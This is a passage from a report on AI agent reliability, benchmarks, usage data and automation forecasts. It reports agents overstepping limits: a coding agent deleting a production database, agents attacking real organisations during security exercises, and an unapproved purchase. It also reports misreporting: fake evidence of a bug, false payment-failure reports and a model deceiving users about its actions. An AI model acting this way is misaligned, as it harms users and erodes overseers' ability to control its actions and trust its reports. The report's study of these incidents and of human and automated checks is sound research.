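More recent rankings compare models with each other, so they do not show how a model would do against a professional. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and gives Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 1866, nine points ahead of the next model. The scores use the Elo system, as in chess, and a nine-point lead means that Opus 5.5 would win about 51% of the time against the runner-up.

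A win rate of 74% doesn't measure how bad the agent's losses are, so it isn't enough by itself to justify letting the agent work alone. Suppose judges score work out of ten and a client needs at least a five. A professional scores seven on every task. The agent scores eight on 74 tasks out of 100 and three on the other 26. The agent wins 74% of the comparisons, but 26 of its results are unusable, while all of the professional's are usable. A second agent that scored six every time would lose every comparison with the professional, even though all its work would meet the client's needs.

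Leaving the first agent alone on a typical GDPval task saves seven hours of labour. By the break-even formula given earlier, this is worthwhile only if a failure does less than 27 hours' worth of damage (7 ÷ 0.26). Some losing entries are surely usable, so the true failure rate may be much lower than 26%. If it were 5%, the limit would rise to 140 hours. Errors in many internal documents would fall within that limit, but a mispriced contract or a wrongly refused insurance claim probably would not.

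Winning entries can also be unusable. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how the judges compare entries, including whether they think like a paying customer or favor work that looks polished. An expert who has not checked the calculation in a price quote may prefer the better-looking version with the wrong total.

The tasks are also simpler than ordinary office work. Everything the model needs is in the instructions and attached files or can be found on the web, and it never has to ask anyone what they meant. Brand and Burnham expect models that score high on GDPval to change office jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time delegating and checking. So GDPval mostly tests for the non-coding equivalent of threshold (a), which is supervised help that saves time, and the results there are encouraging. They are weak evidence on (b) and almost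 no evidence on (c).

In November, OpenAI advertised "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The same month, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet one employer's standard. The difference between winning comparisons and meeting a standard may explain this apparent conflict. Both statements could be true if the model's typical output is as good as a professional's but it fails more often or more seriously.

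### Sudden surges or a rising tide

In April 2026, researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group that studies the economics of computing, asked whether AI masters new work suddenly or gradually. In the sudden pattern, which they called "crashing waves", models go from nearly always failing a set of tasks to nearly always succeeding within a few years. In the gradual pattern, a "rising tide", models improve a little at a time on many tasks at once, which would give workers much more warning.

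The July revision of *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 6,000 tasks, twice as many as the April version. The tasks come from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the work done in each occupation, limited to those a language model could attempt using text alone. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of the results. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues concluded that progress is mostly a "rising tide", meaning gradual improvement across many tasks.

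MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts this with METR's results, which look more like a wave. One way to compare the two is to estimate how long the success rate on tasks of a fixed length would take to rise from 10% to 90%. On METR's logistic curve, with the slope implied by its first results for GPT-5, that takes about eight doublings of the time horizon, or two to five years depending on the doubling time. If the MIT success rates also follow a logistic curve, the same rise would take about 12 years at their recent pace.

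Differences in the tasks probably explain part of the gap. METR's tasks are mostly software, while the MIT tasks come from the whole economy and people judge the results. The MIT trend also stops in 2025, before many of the gains in the other trials. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in the eight months after the index was released, and the best GDPval score went from 47% to 74% in under five months. Both look more like sudden jumps than gradual improvement, although changes to the set-up account for some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index.

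The MIT study counts work of minimally sufficient quality as a "success". Workers scored each result from one to nine, and a seven meant that they could use it without edits. Fortune (2026), reporting on the April version, said that roughly 65% of tasks reached a seven in late 2025. The chance of a nine, or "superior" work, never exceeded 50%. A model can therefore be good enough for many tasks without being very good at them, whereas the agent in the GDPval example was usually excellent but sometimes useless.

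The April version projected success rates of 80% to 95% on most of the tasks by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). The revision projects 88% to 97% by 2030, or about one to one and a half nines of reliability, which is still short of full automation. If failures kept falling at the same proportional rate after 2030, models would reach three nines (99.9%) around 2037 at the fast end of the projection and in the early 2050s at the slow end.

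Those dates are a rough extrapolation that Mertens and colleagues do not make, and they describe an average over thousands of tasks. A company would start with the tasks that models do best, and could hand some of them over years before those dates. On threshold (b), the study suggests that by 2030 models will be able to do many text-based tasks whose results take effect without edits, wherever one failure in ten or twenty is tolerable. It also suggests that reaching 99.9% reliability on such tasks will take longer than Karpathy's decade unless progress speeds up.

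Even 97% on every text task would not be enough for threshold (c). Matthias Mertens, the study's lead author, told MIT Sloan that many jobs include tasks "beyond the reach of language models". He expects that by the end of the decade people and AI will divide the work, rather than whole occupations disappearing.

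## What agents do in everyday use

People now give agents far more work than any trial could include. Records of that work show how long people leave an agent alone, how carefully they check its work, and what happens when they don't check carefully. The records are most complete for coding, where agents leave public traces of their work.

### Code that agents write and people accept

Programmers on GitHub save changes to code as "commits" and propose changes to a project in "pull requests". Amplifying (2026), which keeps a daily index of coding agents, had counted 225.8 million public commits and pull requests by agents as of 1 December. Claude Code accounted for 83% of them, although the index counts different units for different agents. Of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests, 17.8% carried a visible sign of an agent. The true share could be higher, because agents' work does not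 always carry such a sign and the index does not cover companies' private code.

Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study in which people merged about 81% of agents' pull requests. The acceptance rate in METR's study of maintainers was roughly half, but the 81% is a result for agents and their users together, since a programmer can throw away bad attempts before proposing anything and repair the rest before merging it.

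A merge does not prove that anyone examined the code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* includes a sample of 268 agent pull requests that larger projects merged in July and August 2026. GitHub recorded no human reviewer other than the author for 54.5% of them, though the sample is small and the true share could be from about half to three-fifths. Half of the Claude Code pull requests were merged within 20 minutes. A pull request's author may still have read or run the code.

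### How long people leave an agent alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so it probably came from users' increasing trust as well as from better models. These figures are nearly a year old, and by August Anthropic was describing a customer that ran research agents overnight.

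People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, on about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had largely stopped approving each step and were watching for trouble instead. If interruptions are independent, a 9% chance per turn means that an experienced user steps in at least once in about 30% of four-turn sessions.

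Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at nearly five hours, while even the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes, although Anthropic acknowledged that the two figures measure different things. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the model's 80% horizon was only 49 minutes, so users who gave it little autonomy may have been judging its reliability quite well.

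Success rates in real sessions are hard to establish. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to analyze about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude took around ten actions in response to each. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of those about how to do it.

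The strictest measure, "verified success", required hard evidence such as passing tests or saved code. Users whom the classifier rated as novices at the task reached it in 15% of sessions, and those rated intermediate or better did so in 28% to 33%. The loosest measure required only partial success. Novices reached it in 77% of sessions and the more skilled users in 91% to 92%, so even by this measure agents working with competent users achieved only about one nine (90%) of reliability. The two measures differ so much because a session can go well without leaving proof.

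Some of that reliability came from the user. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Anthropic could not observe what happened to the work afterwards, so a session that ended with passing tests counts as a success even if the user discarded the code the next day.

### Approval without looking

Supervision prevents harm only if the person checking catches the failures. Claude Code used to ask permission before each risky action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most were presumably for harmless commands, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they read plans but approve permission requests without reading them.

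Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Testers also became less attentive over time, with the refusal rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands.

A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands adds only about 0.06 of a nine of reliability, while a check that catches 89% adds almost a full nine. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real programmer would, and Anthropic published the results to justify making the automated check the default. Still, the true human catch rate would have to be many times higher than the measured one for this kind of approval to count as real supervision.

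By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests altogether. Coding therefore now falls under two of the thresholds set out at the start. A person or a test suite can still check the finished code before anyone relies on it, as in (a), but many of the commands the agent runs along the way take effect without a human check, as in (b), so a command could delete files before anyone reviews it.

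Irreversible actions are rare so far. Anthropic sampled almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and classified 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats that figure as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

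### Agents that shop and send email

Consumer agents have fewer checks than coding agents, and their mistakes directly affect other people. Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI launched Dots later that month. Both can use a person's accounts to send messages and make purchases. According to *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by mid-November, and about a quarter of those who had set up accounts were using it daily.

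Paul, a Reuters reporter, read more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour. One employee used Muse to check the weather for fishing and received two bank balances that were not his. Another got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had not connected to Muse. Meta called the cases isolated and said that in many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts, the model had made up the information. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real, but it reproduced the access to Signal messages with testers from Signal and a research institute. Muse obtained that access through permissions that users grant during set-up.

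Other failures involved transactions. Brown's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* describes a hotel booking in Santa Monica. According to Le Fil IA's summary, *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), Muse reported that the payment had failed when the card had been charged, and it booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff cancelled one of the bookings. The false report matters as much as the double booking, because a user who believes it has no reason to look for the error.

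An agent's mistake can be hard to tell from a misunderstanding about permission. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a seller on Facebook Marketplace whose agent, Meta's Muse, agreed a price, gave out his address and arranged a pickup without his realising that anyone was coming. According to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026), the seller had turned on a standing setting that let Muse reply to buyers, but expected it to ask again before a visit. Muse may have done what the setting allowed, though a human assistant would probably have told him that a stranger was on the way.

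In a brief test, Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer let a Dot, one of OpenAI's work agents, decline an interview that clashed with his schedule, answer a bookkeeper's questions and help fill in an insurance form. He thought it highly capable, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The same week, OpenAI said it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

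A Dot did worse on a longer job, organising an office move for a start-up founder. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенту OpenAI доручили переїзд офісу, а він засипав усіх листами* (2026), which retells a Business Insider story, reports that it sent about 300 emails to movers, insurers and building managers over several days. It wrote to people three or four times in a row, and checked whether a 9:00 appointment meant Pacific time. When the founder looked in, it had not confirmed a mover. It had asked him questions several times, and each time he told it to manage by itself. OpenAI checks the recipient and content of each email before a Dot sends it, but checking emails one at a time could still approve all 300, because the problem was how many it sent.

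These reports give no error or complaint rate for either product, and two dozen posts reveal little about how often either one fails. If every Muse download led to an account, roughly 2.5 million people would use it each day. If each person gave it one task and it succeeded 99.9% of the time, which would be remarkable for an agent today, it would still fail about 2,500 times a day.

Some of the agent's successes may be the work of humans. Meta tested passing some of Muse's phone calls to a "human concierge", according to *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026). Karpathy suspected the same kind of hidden supervision in driverless cars.

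### Four failures, and what contained them

The best-known failure of a coding agent happened in July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted a production database that held records of more than 1,200 executives. Jason Lemkin, an investor, was using the agent to build an app. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered all of it with Replit's ordinary rollback feature. Replit later separated test databases from live ones.

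OpenAI's Operator had no undo feature. In February 2025 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31 including delivery without asking him, although OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying anything. The loss was small only because eggs are inexpensive. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of error, listing "model mistakes" among three areas of risk in its *Operator System Card*.

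In the most serious cases, models being tested entered real outside systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving seven runs, in which Claude models attacked real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In another, a model mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

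Anthropic blamed both the configuration and the models, which tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real and took harmful actions to finish the task. The tests ran without the safeguards that ship with released models. One model stopped its attack once it realised the target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued. Its good behaviour was partly luck, as a single benchmark success can be. In a simulated version of the worst incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for the model involved.

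In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes a failure that did little harm and did not put him off using agents. In 2025 he asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug, and it named several wrong ones. When he asked for proof, it produced a convincing video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu was suspicious, tried the steps by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial environment to fake the result.

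The next change Codex identified was the right one, and Luu judged that the exercise had still saved him a lot of time, since testing a few candidates was much faster than searching through the changes himself. Someone who could not reproduce the bug by hand would have had only the video as evidence. Luu later set up a process that turns customers' complaints into proposed fixes, with a person reviewing each one, and so far he knows of no case in which it produced a fix for a nonexistent bug.

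### Why incident counts say little about reliability

The number of public incidents equals the number of tasks times the failure rate times the share of failures that somebody notices and reports. Only the failure rate measures reliability, and the other two factors have been changing fast.

Suppose agents perform a million tasks a month and fail on 1% of them, or 10,000. A year later, the failure rate has fallen tenfold, to 0.1%, but people give agents 30 times as many tasks, so monthly failures have tripled to 30,000. A person who delegates 100 tasks a month now sees a failure about every ten months, instead of about once a month. If people also became twice as likely to report a failure, the number of reports would rise sixfold.

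Conversely, a company's agents could look safer only because it gave them easier tasks or because customers stopped trusting them with anything important. Failures also differ in severity, so even an accurate failure rate would count a badly worded email the same as a deleted database.

Anthropic's assessment is unusual because it gives the number of runs searched. The company first reported six runs out of the 141,006 it had reviewed (Willison, 2026), or about one in 23,500. Later it found a seventh and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 without any change in the models. Neither rate measures how often a model attacks a real system when it has the chance, which would be more useful to know, because most of the 481 million runs probably never offered that chance.

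Anthropic examined only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, and found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with its automated check. These percentages can mislead because they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. If the system flagged one session in 1,000 and missed no harmful ones, the 6.3% would amount to about one session in 16,000. The comparison between the two modes is also weak, because users choose the mode and may choose differently for risky work.

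Public lists of incidents depend on what companies look for and decide to disclose. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases, the earliest from April. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. The lack of reported cases in the spring therefore did not show that none had occurred. Anthropic also changed its explanation, calling the incidents closer to operational failures in July and the models' behaviour misaligned in September.

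People who compile incident lists also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers break-ins at three organisations. The same events could be counted as three incidents, one for each organisation, or as six, one for each run.

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Rabanser, Narayanan and colleagues propose a reporting system for agents like the one in American aviation, which collects anonymous accounts of mistakes and near misses. These reports would help engineers learn why agents fail, but because they are voluntary, they would not by themselves produce a failure rate. Analysts can calculate accident rates in aviation because flight hours are also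 recorded, but there is no comparable public record of the tasks agents attempt.

Adoption figures count use but leave out failures. The spread of coding agents, which people often take as proof that they have become dependable, could also come from faster checking. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time wastes time if checking its work takes two-thirds as long as doing the work by hand, because a person must also redo the failures. If better tests cut checking to one-fifth, the same agent saves 40% of the time, and more people will want it. Princeton University researchers say coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the output.

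The usage data are good evidence that agents save time in supervised coding, since programmers who lost time would presumably stop using them, but weak evidence about unattended work. The incidents show that severe failures still happen with recent models, but they are not enough to tell whether the rate is rising or falling.

### Slow diffusion and the exception of coding

In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that even if agents are improving quickly, their effect on most jobs will lag behind. He defends the view that he and Kapoor call "AI as normal technology". They accept that AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but expect it to spread through the economy in stages, as earlier technologies did, with long delays between an invention and its effects.

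Electricity is the standard example of a technology whose benefits came slowly. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little at first. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, and that took decades.

On this account, agents face two such delays. The first comes from reliability, since a bank cannot hand over payments to an agent that only usually gets them right. The second is organisational. Even with a better model, somebody has to decide what the agent may access, who answers for its mistakes and what the staff do instead.

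Some evidence from outside coding supports the forecasts that reliable agents are a decade or more away. In Anthropic's sample from early 2026, software engineering made up nearly half of agents' actions, and no other field more than a few per cent. Some banks and retailers have blocked consumer agents, Paul reports, and Meta's terms hold users responsible for what Muse does. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money.

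Developers adopted coding agents much faster than a general theory of slow diffusion would predict, and much faster than factories adopted electric motors. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found signs of coding agents in 15.85% to 22.60% of 129,134 GitHub projects, which it calls very high for a technology only a few months old. The adopters included established organisations as well as hobbyists. By June, Anthropic reported that the share of projects with agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

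Narayanan acknowledges that software engineers and AI researchers have had to adapt first. His argument can explain this, because both delays are short in coding. Tests reduce the need for reliability, and programmers can undo a bad change. Software companies also had little to reorganise, because they had a procedure for reviewing pull requests long before agents started writing them.

Defended that way, the theory gives less reason to expect slow change everywhere. If coding changed quickly because the work is easy to check and reverse, other work with those features should change quickly too, and companies can add those features deliberately. This may already be happening among people who use coding agents. Data analysis and writing grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Agents can also operate software that companies already own, whereas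 factories could not so easily run their steam-era machinery with electric motors. The delay should remain longest where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, as in medicine or law, because checking the work there takes nearly as much skill as doing it.

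## How forecasters and expert panels have changed their dates

Most predictions about agents are too vague to check. A few forecasters publish a date, a probability and a definition, and revise them publicly. Since early 2025 they have moved their dates both earlier and later. In late 2026, the best-known forecasts for AI that can do all office work are still more than 20 years apart.

### A panel that expects it around 2050

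The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). Members of the public answer the same questions. The institute polled them between 20 April and 11 May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

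One question concerned AGI, defined as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is professionals' performance in 2025, so it will not rise as people get better tools. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces.

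The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

People who quote these dates often drop the assumption. With a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the experts' overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and even odds come only in about 2057. (This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the next.)

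The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is slightly different from asking when it will arrive. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, but thinks that colleagues will argue about it for three years, should answer 2043. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises this objection to an earlier question of the same kind and argues that respondents probably misread it. The organisers corrected their description of that question but maintained that their main findings stood. The institute's wording may make the dates somewhat later, though hardly by decades.

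The institute gives no earlier forecast for the same milestone, so nobody can say how far the 2050 median has moved. It repeated one question from summer 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of respondents moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one level. These shifts are small for a period in which METR's longest 50% horizon grew about fivefold.

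Superforecasters may have moved their dates much further since 2022, when the institute held a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives an earlier superforecaster median for AGI of 2081, 34 years later than the forecast made in 2026. But that number is second-hand, and if it comes from the tournament, it also used a different definition of AGI.

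### A forecast that METR's data nearly overtook

In the spring survey, panelists also estimated the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, a question METR could settle within months. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median estimate was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added the early Mythos Preview to its chart, at 3 hours 6 minutes.

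The business-school professor Ethan Mollick slightly overstated the result when he reported that AI had overtaken the superforecasters' prediction within weeks. The new record exceeded the public's median forecast but was 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'. METR's 95% interval ran from 1.6 to 6.7 hours, so the model's true horizon could have been well below or well above all three medians.

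The forecasters were still too cautious. They predicted that the record would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.5 in a little over eight months, which is 1.2 doublings, or one about every seven months. That was METR's long-run pace, but on its January suite METR had already measured a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate the record would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of December. The superforecasters seem to have expected the recent acceleration to fade.

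METR's later figures probably put the record 80% horizon past 3.5 hours. Kinniment and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November. In METR's spring data, the 50% horizon was between 4.3 and 10.3 times the 80% horizon. At those ratios, the new 80% horizon would be between 2.6 and 6.3 hours, and it would be above 3.5 hours using the ratios of five of the six models in the spring data.

The same panelists predicted when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above the early Mythos Preview's horizon. Those doublings would take about six months if horizons double every 131 days, or just under ten months if they double every seven months. The experts' date therefore looks about three years too late unless progress slows sharply.

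### Later dates in 2025, earlier ones in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that relied heavily on METR's chart, publishes some of the earliest dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. That was the forecasters' single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later, though many readers took 2027 as the median. A forecaster's median falls later than the most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of late dates.

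The first revisions were towards later dates. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began 2025 with a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), posted that August, he lowered this to 15%, and his chance for the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours was plausible by August, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. Horizons were doubling every 135 days in 2025, faster than before, but he suspected a one-off jump and expected them to double about every 170 days from then on.

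Greenblatt's argument depended on reliability as well as capability. He thought AI research might start to speed up substantially once agents could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. GPT-5's horizon at that success rate was 25 minutes. Reaching a working month, or about 167 hours, would require 8.6 doublings, or four years at 170 days each. To get there by the start of 2028, horizons would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he expected perhaps two more years before AI could do all research engineering, because benchmark tasks leave out much of the work.

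The doubling time is the most outdated part of this argument. Kinniment and colleagues measured 3.6 months, and at that rate agents would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in spring 2028 instead of summer 2029. The argument's two-year allowance for everything the benchmarks miss does not change, since METR's tasks cannot test it.

During 2025, the AI Futures Project also moved its dates later, though gradually. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stressed the gradual pace in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, after some news coverage of their revisions. The table shows the dates given by two of the project's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. An "Automated Coder" exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists when a company would rather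 rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, slightly harder than an Automated Coder | Later than 2027 | 2030 |
| End of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Not given here |
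| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone being forecast changed twice, and both times the dates moved less than they would have for a fixed milestone. Lifland's date got later in 2025 even though the milestone became easier, and the 2026 dates got earlier even though it became harder.

Both milestones require reliability, because a company that has laid off its engineers has nobody left to check the code. They are close to threshold (c), an agent that can replace an employee, but each covers only one occupation. However, the comparison is with people who have no AI, so a company might still do best by keeping both people and AI.

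AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave several reasons for the turn in April. METR's new suite showed a faster trend and new models had stayed on it, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Coding agents had also become far more popular, and Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion in early February. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

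That last reason is a judgment about one model, and it accounts for much of the change in Kokotajlo's forecast. If horizons double at a constant rate from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the faster doubling time shortens his wait by about 18 months, and the lower requirement shortens it by another six.

This simple arithmetic gives autumn 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's own date. The project's model can give earlier dates because it allows each doubling to come faster than the last. Nobody knows how much faster, and according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), this one assumption could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's simpler model has eight parameters instead of 33.

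In August the AI Futures Project reduced its reliance on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. It now prefers to measure coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these figures, the excess takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

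The evidence for an uplift of 2 is poor. Anthropic's employees put theirs at 4 in an internal survey. METR found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought its study was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays Kokotajlo's date by only a year. A slower trend would delay it more. If the uplift's excess over 1 takes ten months to double, the date moves to early 2030.

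Greenblatt had also reversed himself by then. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he wrote that two models released in late 2025 had beaten his expectations and that a successor had beaten them again. He had also seen agents complete very large software projects whose results were easy to check. A summary of the post, *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, puts his new estimate of the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 30%, double his August 2025 figure and slightly above his original 25%. It lists "stupid errors" in empirical research among the problems still holding agents back.

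The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

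These dates came from several methods, most of which gave a result between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because many of the methods use data from a single company, and METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3. METR also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He complained that many people who revised their dates after METR's report were making up for having ignored months of evidence. He also reported that Patel, who interviewed Karpathy in 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

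### How earlier forecasts have scored

Most forecasters who published numbers in 2025 underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

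The worst misses were in mathematics. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, ten months after the report.

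*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress, but most other forecasts underestimated it by more. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on the scenario's measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By August the group estimated the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, though they had committed to numbers in advance.

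This record is a good reason to distrust slow forecasts of benchmark scores, but a much weaker reason to distrust slow forecasts about replacing employees. Almost all the questions are about what AI can do or how much of it companies sell, and none measures how often agents fail when nobody is checking. Most forecasters also expected little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

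Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. By November the best public model had reached 27 hours, close to her original median, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which may have lowered the figure.

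### Why the dates are still so far apart

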